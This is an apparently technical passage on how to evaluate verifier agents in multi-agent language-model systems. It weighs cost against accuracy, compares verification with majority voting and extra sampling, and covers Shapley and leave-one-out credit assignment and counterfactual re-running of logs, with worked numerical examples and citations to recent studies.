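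The verifier with the lowest cost per extra correct answer is not always the best choice. Suppose a simpler verifier costs $20 and adds 30 correct answers, or $0.67 each. Switching to the verifier in the running example costs another $66 and adds another 30 correct answers, or $2.20 each. The switch is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than $2.20.

The total cost should include every model call the check involves. *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, for example, divides its checking among six model roles. The cost also depends on how much evidence the verifier reads. *MAS-Loop* (2026) compares judging a multi-agent system from its design alone with judging it from a record of it at work. Reading the record took roughly four times as many tokens but gave better results.

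### Alternatives with the same budget

At least four alternatives could use the verifier's budget:

- **More samples and a majority vote.** The generator answers each task several times, and the system returns the most common answer. This works for numbers and multiple-choice answers, but not for essays or code changes that are rarely identical.
- **A second attempt.** The system asks the generator to try again or keep working, without any criticism. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues found this almost as good as a critic.
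- **A stronger generator.** The money pays for a better model, or for more reasoning by the same one.
- **An ordinary program.** A test suite or a set of rules checks the work. It costs little to run, but someone has to write and maintain it, so its cost per task depends on how many tasks it will check.

If a fresh answer costs $0.20, the same as a revision, $86 buys 430 of them. That is less than one extra answer per task, but enough for a three-way vote on 215 tasks. Suppose the evaluator spends the money on the tasks that look hardest and accuracy rises by 4 points.

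| | Verifier | Extra samples |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost | $86 | $86 |
| Correct answers | 860 | 840 |
| Gain over the generator alone | 6 points | 4 points |
| Cost per extra correct answer | $1.43 | $2.15 |

The verifier's advantage is now 2 points, not 6, and confirming a difference that small takes a much larger experiment.

The best use of the budget can also depend on its size. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with a verifier that writes out its reasoning and selects the best solution. Llama-3.1-8B generated the solutions and, after further training, also checked them. On 128 competition mathematics problems, the verifier needed a quarter as many solutions to match majority voting.

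That comparison left out the cost of checking. If generating one solution costs 1 unit, the total cost is

*S* × (1 + *λV*),

where *S* is the number of solutions, *V* the number of checks per solution, and *λ* the length of a check relative to a solution. In this experiment *V* was 32 and *λ* was 2, so one checked solution cost as much as 65 unchecked ones. When Singhi and colleagues counted this cost, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation as majority voting to match its performance. To beat voting's best result by 3.8%, it needed 128 times as much.

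Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so the verifier was the better choice at very large budgets. The verifier also helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong. These figures come from a small 2024 model checking each solution 32 times, so they don't apply directly to a system that checks once. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) argues for verifiers that score an answer without first writing a long chain of reasoning, which leaves more of the budget for generating solutions.

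### Checking intermediate steps

In *MAS-ProVe*, Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking work in progress helps multi-agent systems. They used six existing systems, with GPT-5-mini as the main model, on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and part of GAIA. At each step the system generated three candidates, and a verifier chose the one to continue from. A step was either a single agent's output or a full round of work by the team of agents.

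They tried three kinds of verifier: GPT-5-mini as a judge, a reward model trained to score finished answers, and a process reward model trained to score steps in mathematical reasoning. The six systems, three benchmarks and two kinds of step give 36 comparisons for each verifier. The table summarises the differences between the published average scores.

| Verifier | Comparisons in which the score rose | Average change | Range |
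|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 29 of 36 | +4.1 points | −8.5 to +12.2 |
| Reward model | 22 of 36 | +1.4 | −12.9 to +11.4 |
| Process reward model | 16 of 36 | −1.5 | −15.6 to +8.5 |

The individual results are noisy. Each mathematics benchmark had at most 30 problems, and the standard deviation across three runs reached 15 points. The average for the judge is more reliable than any single comparison, but the 36 comparisons share systems and problems, so they are not independent.

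Choosing among the three candidates at random would do no better on average than an ordinary run, so the judge's choices probably contributed something. However, the system generated and judged three candidates at every step, while the baseline was a single ordinary run. A majority vote over three ordinary runs would be a fairer baseline on the mathematics problems. Venkataramani and colleagues report the share of problems solved in at least one of three ordinary runs, which is the highest score any verifier could reach by choosing among those runs. Some systems beat this figure, but only when their best settings were chosen after seeing the scores.

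Majority voting could be a strong alternative to checking, because checking mostly helped the systems solve problems more consistently, and voting also improves consistency on any problem that the system gets right more often than not. Checking rarely produced reliable success on problems that had failed in all three ordinary runs.

The experiment also suggests ways to save money. When it checked each agent's output, GPT-5-mini raised scores by an average of 4.9 points, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini raised them by about 3. For MaAS, one of the systems with the longest records, replacing the full history with a summary reduced average use from 8,826 tokens per question to 651. With the summary, scores were slightly higher on the mathematics problems and slightly lower on GAIA.

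### Feedback from running the code

In machine-learning tasks, an agent can often get useful feedback just by running its code. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* (ICML 2026) tested this on 100 Kaggle competitions, in which entrants build predictive models. The researchers built one agent with parts they could switch on or off and ran 16 versions of it, each with three random seeds. Every run used DeepSeek-V3.2 and had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor.

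The basic version is a single agent that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and scores, and revises. More rounds helped on the 75 past competitions in MLE-Bench, but with diminishing returns.

| Rounds | Score | Cost per run | Cost of each added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7 | $0.42 | |
| 3 | 38.4 | $1.16 | $0.04 |
| 5 | 45.6 | $1.84 | $0.09 |
| 10 | 52.4 | $3.52 | $0.25 |

Splitting the work among an explorer, a builder and an evaluator, which checks for errors before submission, lowered the ten-round score to 44.1. A single agent scored higher with five rounds. Adding memory and planning to the split lowered the score to 38.7 and used 2.9 times as many tokens as the basic version. At the same price per token, a run would cost about $10, while a single agent reached that score for $1.16.

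These results do not show that the evaluator itself was harmful, because the researchers never added it without the explorer. The most common cause of failure in the three-agent version was poor coordination, such as agents producing outputs that did not fit together. The researchers also tested only one model and one way of organising the agents.

The benefit of feedback is uncertain too, since the ten-round agent spent over eight times as much as the one-round agent. Comparing it with the best of ten independent attempts, chosen on held-out data, would separate the effect of feedback from the effect of more attempts. *Investigating Component Contributions* attributes most of the gain to fixing buggy first drafts, but independent attempts might also avoid those bugs. The feedback could also include leaderboard scores, and the study measured performance by rank on the public leaderboard,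 so part of the gain may come from tuning to the test.

### When a program already checks the answers

Mouzouni (2026), in *The Verifier Is All You Need*, compared six more elaborate designs with plain sampling and found that none improved on it. In plain sampling, one model writes several programs independently, and the system runs each in an isolated environment and returns the first that passes a check.

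| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Allocating work by a game-theoretic rule | No significant difference from random allocation |
| Giving the generator a critic's feedback on failures | 40% compared with 43% |
| Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 | About the same |
| Using a model specialised in code | Worse than a general model |
| Combining three different models | 16.5% compared with 17.4% for one |
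| Passing information between rounds of attempts | 43.3% for both |

The critic result comes from only 30 tasks, so 40% and 43% correspond to 12 and 13 tasks solved. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95% margin on the difference is about 25 points either way. A helpful critic could easily go unnoticed in a test this small, so "no improvement found" is a safer conclusion than Mouzouni's claim that the architecture does not matter.

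All six designs also kept the program that ran and checked the answers, so the experiment tests whether a critic adds anything to an existing check, not whether checking is useful. A model that combined candidate answers without such a program raised accuracy by 14 to 29 points on mathematics tasks but lowered it by 3 to 23 points on visual puzzles. Mouzouni's explanation is that the model can check a mathematical answer by rereading it but has to solve a puzzle again to check it.

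Sampling with a program check can also be compared with using a stronger generator. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, sampling with the check solved 23, while o4-mini, the stronger generator, solved 24 at 2.2 times the cost. A difference of one problem could easily be chance, and whether it justifies the extra cost depends on the value of a correct answer.

The paper's best score, 97% on the HumanEval programming benchmark, is less informative. It counts a task as solved if any of 16 attempts passes the tests, while the headline comparison gives OpenAI's o1 only one attempt. The score also depends on the tests to identify correct programs, and they are not always reliable.

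### Why accepting wrong answers limits repeated sampling

A system can keep generating answers until the verifier accepts one, but every attempt gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer. In the running example, 760 of the 820 accepted answers were correct, or 92.7%. If every task were equally difficult, repeated sampling could never raise accuracy above 92.7%, however many answers the system generated.

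The problem is worse on hard tasks. Suppose the generator gets a hard task wrong 90% of the time and the verifier keeps the same error rates. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 95 of the 100 correct answers and 270 of the 900 wrong ones, so about three-quarters of the answers it accepts are wrong. The system also needs the most attempts on these tasks before the verifier accepts anything.

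*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated this with programming tasks, using HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the grader. Programs by weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the larger set. As a result, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling. The researchers would have missed this if they had also used the original tests as the grader.

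Later work supports the basic concern but shows that more checking can still help. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that verifier-guided search beat repeated sampling with few samples, but eventually did worse as the number grew. By contrast, *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) found sustained improvement from combining random sampling with a model checking its own answers. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning performance above o1-Preview's.

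These findings are compatible because performance can improve for a long time before it reaches a ceiling, and better checking raises that ceiling. If the running example's verifier made its mistakes at random, requiring two acceptances would cut the false-acceptance rate from 30% to 9% and raise the false-rejection rate from 5% to about 10%. If it always missed the same errors, the second check would add cost without catching more errors. An evaluator can tell which case is closer to the truth by running the verifier twice on a sample of known errors.

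### Weighting errors by severity

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. A task with no passing program counted as 0. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation. With a high enough penalty, making no attempt was best.

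A verifier that lowers accuracy can also be worthwhile once errors are weighted by severity. At a 2% error rate, the verifier in the running example repairs 7 answers per 1,000 tasks and damages about 12, which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. If each repair saves $1,000 and each damaged answer costs $100, the repairs save $7,000 and the damage costs about $1,200, for a net gain of about $5,800 before checking costs of about $63.

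With *p*, *r* and *d* as in the formula for net gain, the value per task before checking costs is

*p*·*r* × (saving per repair) − (1 − *p*)·*d* × (cost per damaged answer).

With these weights, the break-even error rate falls from 3.4% to about 0.36%. At a 2% error rate, the verifier is worthwhile if the value of a repair is at least 1.75 times the harm of a damaged answer, again excluding the cost of checking. Reporting this ratio lets readers compare it with their own estimate.

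The tenfold difference between $1,000 and $100 needs justification. It may be reasonable for a verifier that blocks payments, because a missed error sends money to the wrong account while a false rejection only delays a valid payment. But when a generator revises its answer, damage is a new error. If that error costs $1,000 like any other, the verifier loses about $5,250 per 1,000 tasks instead of gaining $5,800. Miscorrections do not affect accuracy, but they also matter because they can replace a minor error with a severe one or the reverse.

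An average cost per error is especially unreliable when it depends on rare, severe errors. If 19 of the 20 errors in every 1,000 tasks are harmless and one costs $20,000, the average is still $1,000, but the verifier's value now depends almost entirely on how often it catches the severe error. In the earlier example, the verifier's recall was 70% overall but 30% on severe errors. If the generator repairs half of the errors the verifier catches, the expected saving is $3,000 instead of $7,000. Subtracting the same $1,200 for damage leaves about $1,800.

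Even that estimate is imprecise, because the 95% interval for recall on severe errors, 15% to 52%, puts the gain anywhere between about $300 and $4,000. The frequency of severe errors is also uncertain. If they occur on average once per 1,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none and a 26% chance of containing two or more. Estimating the frequency more precisely requires a larger set of natural cases.

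The evaluator should report repairs and damage separately for each level of severity before combining them into a total. It can also help to recalculate the total with different severity weights and different rates of severe error. If a plausible change makes the verifier cost more than it saves, the single dollar figure is not a good basis for the decision.

### Delay and human time

False alarms can cost more in staff time than in computation. At a 2% error rate, the verifier makes 63 rejections per 1,000 tasks, and 49 of them are wrong. Suppose a person paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes examining each rejection before the generator revises anything. That adds $630, ten times the cost of the model calls. The person has to examine all 63 because nobody knows in advance which rejections are justified.

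This review might still pay for itself. If the reviewer recognised every false rejection, the system would avoid all 12 damaged answers, saving about $1,200 at $100 each. However, reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing alarms too quickly. Planting a few errors among the rejections would show whether reviewers still recognise real problems.

A verifier delays every task, including those the generator got right. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and a revision takes two minutes. At the original 20% error rate, the average added delay is about 42 seconds, but 820 of the 1,000 tasks wait 20 seconds and the other 180 wait 140 seconds. The longer delay matters more if a customer is waiting or another agent can't start until the work arrives. Evaluators should report the delay for accepted and rejected work separately.

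Two systems that cost the same can also differ in speed. The generator can produce several samples at once and then take a vote, but it can't revise an answer until the verifier has checked it. Extra samples may therefore be the better choice for a live service, even if adding a verifier would give a few more correct answers for the same money. For work that runs overnight, the delay may not matter.

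## Dividing credit among several agents

A system may have more than one verifier, such as a tester that runs the code and a reviewer that reads it. Credit is hard to divide among them for two reasons. A verifier doesn't produce answers, so every correct answer it contributes to also depends on a generator. Two verifiers may also catch the same errors, so the system might still do well if one of them is removed but do badly if both are.

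### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Let *N* be the full set of agents and *v*(*S*) the system's score when only the agents in group *S* take part. The leave-one-out value of agent *i* is what the system loses when that agent leaves and all the others stay:

leave-one-out value = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

For the Shapley value, the evaluator builds the system up from nothing, one agent at a time, and averages the change in score when agent *i* joins over every possible order:

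Shapley value = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *n* is the number of agents, |*S*| is the number in group *S*, and the sum covers every group that does not contain *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the agents in *S* join before *i*. These orders are used only for averaging, and the verifier still acts after the generator in the real workflow.

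*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) restates a well-known result that only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The credits add up to the total score, agents that add the same amount to every group get the same credit, and an agent's credit does not fall if its contribution to every group stays the same or rises. These conditions are sensible for dividing a total among agents. Someone deciding whether to keep a verifier is not dividing a total, so the result does not show that the Shapley value is the right number for that decision.

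### A worked example with two verifiers

Suppose a generator scores 0.70 alone, 0.80 with either of two verifiers, A or B, and 0.82 with both. Any group without the generator scores 0. The three agents can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Generator adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, A, B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Generator, B, A | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| A, generator, B | 0.80 | 0 | 0.02 |
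| B, generator, A | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A, B, generator | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, generator | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.773 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The evaluator can also take the generator as given and divide only the gain from checking, which is 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12. The verifiers can then be added in two orders, A first or B first, and each verifier's average contribution is (0.10 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.06.

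| Measure | Each verifier | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 | What would the system lose by dropping this verifier and keeping the other? |
| Shapley, generator as a player | 0.023 | How should all three agents share the total score of 0.82? |
| Shapley, generator taken as given | 0.06 | How should the two verifiers share the 0.12 gained by checking? |

If verifier A costs more than a gain of 0.02 is worth, the operator should drop it, whatever its Shapley value. The same applies to B, but only while A stays. Dropping both loses 0.12, three times the 0.04 an operator would expect from adding their leave-one-out values.

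The share of 0.023 is low mainly because each verifier joins before the generator in half of the orders and adds nothing in those orders. It is reasonable if the developers of the generator and the verifiers are dividing one payment. Some training methods also use such shares as rewards, as SHARP does in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026). However, 0.023 is a poor measure of what checking achieves, and 0.06 is a better one.

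A fourth number, 0.10, is the relevant one for deciding whether to add a verifier to a system that has none. For each part of a prompt, *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) reports the Shapley value alongside what the part adds when it joins first and when it joins last. The three figures are equal if the parts do not interact. Here, with the generator already in place, a verifier adds 0.10 when it joins first and 0.02 when it joins last, and its Shapley value is 0.06. The gap between the first two figures shows how much the verifiers overlap.

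We can also show the overlap by splitting the score into terms for what each group of agents adds beyond its smaller groups. The generator alone contributes 0.70. The generator and A together add a further 0.10, as do the generator and B. These terms add up to 0.90, but the full system scores 0.82, so the term for all three agents is −0.08. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the agents in it, so A receives 0.10/2 − 0.08/3, or about 0.023.

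*CO-GRAFT* (2026) reports both the separate terms and the Shapley values for four roles in a search agent. It runs each role with the model from either before or after training, rather than removing the role. For one model, training the reasoning role alone added 18.8 points, and that role's Shapley value was 20.6, so interactions with the other roles made little difference. The −0.08 for the two verifiers is worth publishing because it shows their overlap, which the 0.023 doesn't.

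### When verifiers overlap

In this example, the generator makes 300 errors in 1,000 tasks. If neither verifier damages any correct answers, each leads to 100 repairs on its own, and the two together lead to 120. The system could therefore have repaired 80 of the errors with either verifier alone. If the repairs were independent, this overlap would be only about 33 errors, and the full system would score about 0.87.

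Before running the whole system, an evaluator can check how much two verifiers overlap by showing them the same saved answers and counting the wrong ones that both reject. Song's cross-model study did something similar with planted errors. The count is only a first check, because two verifiers can reject the same answer while only one gives criticism that the generator can use.

Leave-one-out values fall to zero when agents' contributions overlap completely. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, three agents each produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing one agent loses nothing because the others still supply the answer, so all three have a leave-one-out value of 0. Their Shapley values are 14/3 each, so a copy gets the same credit as the original. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* argues that Shapley credit discourages agents from duplicating each other's work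 because a duplicate earns almost nothing, but that reasoning applies to leave-one-out instead.

Adding a copy of a verifier can move credit to the generator. If a system scores 0.70 without its verifier and 0.80 with it, the verifier's Shapley value is 0.05 when the generator is counted as a player. If the operator adds an identical second verifier and the score stays at 0.80, each verifier gets 0.017. Their combined credit falls to 0.033, and the generator gains the difference. When the generator is taken as given, the total verifier credit is 0.10 with one verifier or two.

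Verifiers can also depend on each other. Suppose the system rejects an answer only when verifiers A and B both object, so the score is 0.70 with either one alone and 0.80 with both. Removing either verifier returns the score to 0.70, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0.10. These values add up to 0.20, twice the pair's actual contribution. Leave-one-out values therefore can't be used as shares of the total gain, because their sum is too small when verifiers overlap and too large when verifiers depend on each other.

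Two verifiers require scoring four versions of the system: with neither verifier, only A, only B, and both. Every figure in the first example comes from those four scores. With five verifiers, exact Shapley values require 32 versions, but leave-one-out requires only six. If the verifiers judge finished answers, all versions can reuse the same saved first answers.

Overlapping verifiers have small leave-one-out values, which are also hard to measure. Under Kotawala's formula, detecting a gain of 0.10 with disagreement on 12% of tasks takes fewer than 100 tasks, while detecting a gain of 0.02 can take well over a thousand. A pilot may therefore show clearly that checking helps but not whether the second verifier adds anything.

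### What a credit figure must specify

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, argue that a credit figure has no meaning until the evaluator states three choices:

- the intervention, meaning what the evaluator does to the agent, such as removing it or changing its model
- the weights, meaning which groups of other agents the figure averages over and how much each group counts
- the metric, such as accuracy, cost or an ethics score.

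They tested these choices on four benchmarks: PlanCraft (crafting tasks based on Minecraft), WorkBench (office tasks), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). Each team had four or five specialised agents running on GPT-5.4. Some teams also had an orchestrator, which assigned the work and wrote the final answer. For each benchmark, the researchers used 100 tasks to calculate credit and 200 others to test whether the resulting rankings were useful, and they ran every version three times.

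Removing an agent, replacing its model and improving its prompt gave different rankings. The table shows the effect of each intervention on the success rate in the main experiment. (A useful agent therefore has a negative value under removal.)

| Intervention | Overall effect | Orchestrator | Programmer in LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent | Lowered success in 91% of cases | −16 to −34 points | −62 and −64 points in teams without an orchestrator |
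| Replace its model with GPT-OSS-120B | Raised success in 46% of cases | −4 to +3 points | Lowered success in every arrangement |
| Give it an automatically improved prompt | Raised success in 61% of cases | | +2 to +3 points |

The orchestrator was essential, but a model other than GPT-5.4 could do its job. The LiveCodeBench programmer was also essential, but its prompt had little room for improvement. A ranking of agents that suits one decision may therefore not suit another. Lu and colleagues compared ways of choosing a single agent whose prompt to improve. Choosing by the effect of removing the agent gave an average success rate of 44.2%, while choosing by the leave-one-out effect of the prompt change itself gave 48.0%. Similarly, an operator should test removing a verifier when deciding whether to keep it, and test swapping its model when deciding whether a cheaper one would do.

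A role's name may also not describe everything the agent does. PlanCraft's Validator received much of the credit when credit was measured by removing agents, but it had every crafting tool and was the only agent allowed to declare a task impossible, so its high value doesn't show that checking was valuable. The LiveCodeBench roles are more cleanly separated, because the Tester can run the public examples but can't edit the program, and the Reviewer can only read it. In teams where agents shared findings without an orchestrator, the published measure of concentration implies that the Planner, Tester and Reviewer together received only about 5% of the Shapley credit.

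That share is small partly because of the accounting in the worked example. No LiveCodeBench group can solve a problem without the agent that writes the program, so a Tester or Reviewer adds nothing in half of all groups. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, each verifier's value rose from 0.023 to 0.06. Among the remaining agents, the rank correlation between Shapley and leave-one-out values fell by an average of 0.11, so some of the original agreement between the two measures had come from the essential agent.

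### Asking a model to imagine the agent's absence

Computing exact Shapley values by removal requires running every group of agents, which cost about $705 for one run of the PlanCraft study, summed over its four team arrangements. A cheaper method, which cost about $27, uses a language model to predict what would have happened without an agent. However, its predictions differed from the results of actually removing agents in 30–52% of PlanCraft cases, usually because the model predicted success for a reduced team that failed.

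On PlanCraft, GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, agreed with the real scores less well than GPT-5-mini did. Asking the judge to reason from a rubric, revise its answer or take a majority vote did not consistently help. Some disagreement is unavoidable because agents vary from run to run, but repeated real removals gave much more consistent rankings of the groups, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86. In PlanCraft teams that had both an orchestrator and direct communication between the other agents, the judges' correlations with the real rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.14.

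The judges did best on LiveCodeBench when agents worked independently. In that setting, any team without the programmer obviously fails, and the judges recognised this. The effect of removing a verifier is harder to predict because the team can still produce an answer without it. A judge must know which errors the verifier would have caught and whether the generator would have repaired them.

### When leave-one-out is enough

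Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out identified the key agents with 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than Shapley values. They tested each ranking by removing or changing agents in its order and averaging the success rate as more agents changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the leave-one-out order did worse than the Shapley order by an average of only 0.004 with GPT-5.4 teams and 0.005 with other models.

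This is good evidence for using leave-one-out to find an agent the system can't work without. It is weaker evidence for using it to compare verifiers, whose effects are smaller and may overlap. WorkBench is an example of this problem, because two of its five specialists had the same role, handling customer records and email. In teams without an orchestrator, most agents had leave-one-out values near zero, and the rank correlation with Shapley values under removal was only 0.50 or 0.10, depending on whether the agents communicated.

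*SkillShapley* (2026) also found an advantage for Shapley values, though it ranked steps in an agent's written instructions, not separate agents. On its three tasks, removing the steps with the highest Shapley values first lowered performance faster than removing steps in the order of a leave-one-out ranking. Steps in one set of instructions may overlap more than agents with different tools do, which could explain why the results differ.

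An evaluator can start with leave-one-out, then test removing a few combinations of agents whose work is likely to overlap. If two verifiers both have small values, the next step is to run the system without either. In the worked example, that extra comparison reveals the missing 0.12. Full Shapley values are worth computing mainly when somebody needs to divide a total among the agents.

### An agent can help one metric and harm another

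The choice of metric can reverse a ranking of agents. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical consultation in which specialists discuss a case and a Safety Reviewer checks the result. They replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 27B in one agent at a time and measured accuracy on diagnostic and medical ethics questions.

Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8. An evaluator who looked only at the 100 diagnostic questions might have concluded that the choice of model was unimportant. Replacing the Specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points, so whether the original model helped the Specialist depends on the metric.

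Replacing the models behind the Specialist, the triage agent and a reviewer of the doctors' reasoning raised the ethics score by 4 points without lowering diagnostic accuracy. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. There were only 200 ethics questions in all, so a 4-point gain is just eight more correct answers. Still, the opposite effects illustrate why evidence that an agent lowers the ethics score is a reason to remove it only if the experiment tested removal.

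A verifier with a narrow job needs a metric that covers that job. A privacy checker, for example, may slightly lower the share of completed tasks because it blocks some useful messages. Its credit for task success would then be negative, even if it prevented every leak. The evaluator should therefore report credit separately for each metric.

### Did MetaGPT's tester have anything to catch?

*Agent That Matters*, a paper at an ICLR 2026 workshop, applied this kind of analysis to MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with agents in roles such as product manager, engineer and quality-assurance (QA) engineer. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The product manager was close to a "veto player", an agent without which no group succeeds, while the QA engineer added little or even lowered the score.

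The QA engineer's low value could mean that it checks badly or that the programs contained few errors. Suppose the rest of the team solves 95% of HumanEval's 164 problems, which leaves about eight failures. A verifier with the recovery and loss rates of the running example would recover about three of those failures and lose about two successes, a net gain of about one problem.

HumanEval problems may also be poorly suited to measuring a QA engineer's contribution, because each asks for one short function and states what it should do. In a larger project, a tester can find faults that can hardly occur in such a task, such as two modules that use incompatible data formats or a change that breaks an older feature. The product manager's high value also needs careful interpretation, because the later roles in MetaGPT work from the product manager's requirements. Removing that role may stop the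 process whether or not the requirements improve the code.

To help show which explanation is right, researchers could trace the QA engineer's objections through to the final programs and test the agent on correct programs with errors planted in them. If the QA engineer found most of the planted errors, the tasks were probably the reason for its low value. If it missed them, or objected just as often to the clean programs, the agent itself would be the problem. The finding is a fair reason to leave the QA engineer out on short, easy functions, but not on all tasks.

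### Does removal ignore the order of work?

Jiang and colleagues object to any method that values an agent by comparing groups, because the score *v*(*S*) depends only on which agents are in the group. In a real workflow, the same agents can have different effects depending on the order in which they act and what each one reads. "A team with a verifier" could therefore describe several systems, since the verifier might check every stage or only the final report, as in Singh and Pawar's experiment.

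An evaluator can answer part of this objection by fixing the workflow before measuring anything. Lu and colleagues' definition includes the routes between agents and the rules for running the system when an agent is absent. With these fixed, each group of agents has one well-defined average score. The resulting credit applies only to the verifier's current position. The evaluator would have to move the verifier and run the system again to learn whether another position is better.

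Jiang and colleagues also object that reruns add cost and random variation, because later agents read different messages. But if the goal is to decide whether to drop the verifier, the rerun should include those different messages, because the later agents would have to work without the verifier.

Their own method avoids reruns by tracing the final answer back through the text of a single run. In a test on 50 medical questions, its rankings correlated at 0.81 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out. It did this at about a seventh of the cost of the exact calculation. However, the three agents in that test answered separate parts of the question independently, and the system merged their answers. No agent reviewed another's work, so the test doesn't show how well the method values a verifier.

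A second experiment, on meeting summaries, gives more reason for doubt. The agent responsible for review, backup options and advice received no credit. Removing it also accounted for almost none of the total loss, so the low credit may have been right. In a medical-safety workflow, though, the agent that set the next action and its safety limits received 22% of the credit from the text but accounted for 78% of the loss when the researchers removed agents one at a time.

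The links that the method traces seem to be real. In 149 of 160 cases, a claim usually disappeared when the researchers deleted the earlier text that supposedly supported it. But a verifier's best work may be to keep a false claim out of the answer, and then the finished answer contains no text from which to start tracing.

### Influence is not benefit

Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, rank agents by how much the final output changes when one agent's output changes. A language model rewrites the agent's output to be as different as possible while remaining a valid response to its input, and the rest of the workflow then continues from the rewritten version. The score for each agent has two parts:

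- the change in the final text, measured by the distance between numerical representations of its meaning, minus an allowance for how much the agent's own output changed
- the change in which agents ran and in what order.

Neither part measures whether the answer became better or worse. For a verifier, the rewritten output might be the opposite verdict. If an evaluator changed all 180 rejections in the running example to acceptances, the final answer would change in 120 cases. A measure of influence counts all 120 equally, although 70 are repairs, 40 are miscorrections and 10 are cases of damage.

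A measure of influence can rank a bad verifier highly if the generator follows its advice. A verifier that rejected answers at random would have considerable influence over a compliant generator, and would do mostly harm when errors are rare. A good verifier would have little influence if the generator ignored its objections. Multiplying influence by accuracy doesn't fix this, since a verifier may be accurate on easy errors and influential only on hard ones. The evaluator needs to grade the answers before and after they change.

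Giloni and colleagues tested the method on 30 generated workflows. It ranked the same agent first as a reference method did in 76% of cases, compared with 49% for the best ranking based only on the connections between agents. Both methods measured influence on the final text, so their agreement does not show whether the top-ranked agent made the text more correct.

Measuring influence helps identify where a failure could spread. Giloni and colleagues used their ranking to place filters for harmful content only on the most influential agents, which cut the delay by 27% with little loss of performance. A verifier that can block or redirect the whole system might be worth protecting this way even if its measured benefit is small.

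## Valuing a single verdict by re-running the log

Removing a verifier shows what it contributes over a whole set of tasks, but not whether a particular objection helped. People ask this after a serious failure, when they want to know which decision caused it, and in training, where each verdict needs its own reward. If the system keeps a complete log, an evaluator can reverse the verdict and re-run the task from that point.

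### Running both branches

Suppose the system in the running example has a third agent, an editor, which prepares each answer for delivery and sometimes corrects an error by itself. The verifier rejected a wrong answer, the generator revised it, and the final answer was correct. To price that rejection, the evaluator takes four steps:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the verdict.
2. Insert the original rejection, with its criticism, and run the rest of the system to the end.
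3. Restore the same state, insert "accept" instead, and run the rest again.
4. Repeat both runs several times, grade the final answers, and subtract the success rate after "accept" from the success rate after "reject".

If six of eight runs succeed after the rejection and two of eight after the acceptance, the rejection is worth an estimated 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 of a correct answer. Someone reading only the log would probably credit it with a whole correct answer, because the log doesn't show that the revision sometimes fails and that the editor sometimes fixes the error even after an acceptance.

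The logged run can't replace repeated runs with the rejection, because evaluators tend to pick a run for how it ended. Its outcome is therefore not a fair sample of what usually follows the rejection. Another set of runs, with the verifier's response cut down to the word "reject", would show how much of the value comes from the criticism.

Without the editor, an accepted answer goes out unchanged, so its grade is already known and only the rejection needs re-running. The earlier count of 70 repairs and 10 damaged answers is such a comparison, with one run per rejection.

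### What the log must contain

A re-run is valid only if the evaluator can restore everything that affects the later steps. Chen and colleagues state this condition precisely for their method, C3. Once a message is inserted, the rest of the run must have the same probabilities given the log as given the complete state of the system.

| Case | What happens on a re-run | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
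| Recorded | The log holds every relevant tool result, memory entry and routing decision, and the evaluator restores them all | Right on average |
| Resampled | A random component produces a new result, with the same probabilities as before | Right on average, but noisier |
| Hidden state | Something that affects the outcome is neither recorded nor resampled | No guarantee |

Chen and colleagues treat a system as having hidden state unless someone can show that it belongs in one of the first two rows. Their workflows easily met the condition because each agent read only the task, earlier messages and fixed templates.

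To re-run many verifiers, an evaluator needs more than the saved conversation. A verifier that inspects code also depends on the files in the workspace, so the evaluator needs a copy of those files from just before the verdict. A web search may return pages that have changed since the original run. If the provider has updated the model, the re-run tests a different system. An evaluator also cannot replay a payment or a deletion in the outside world.

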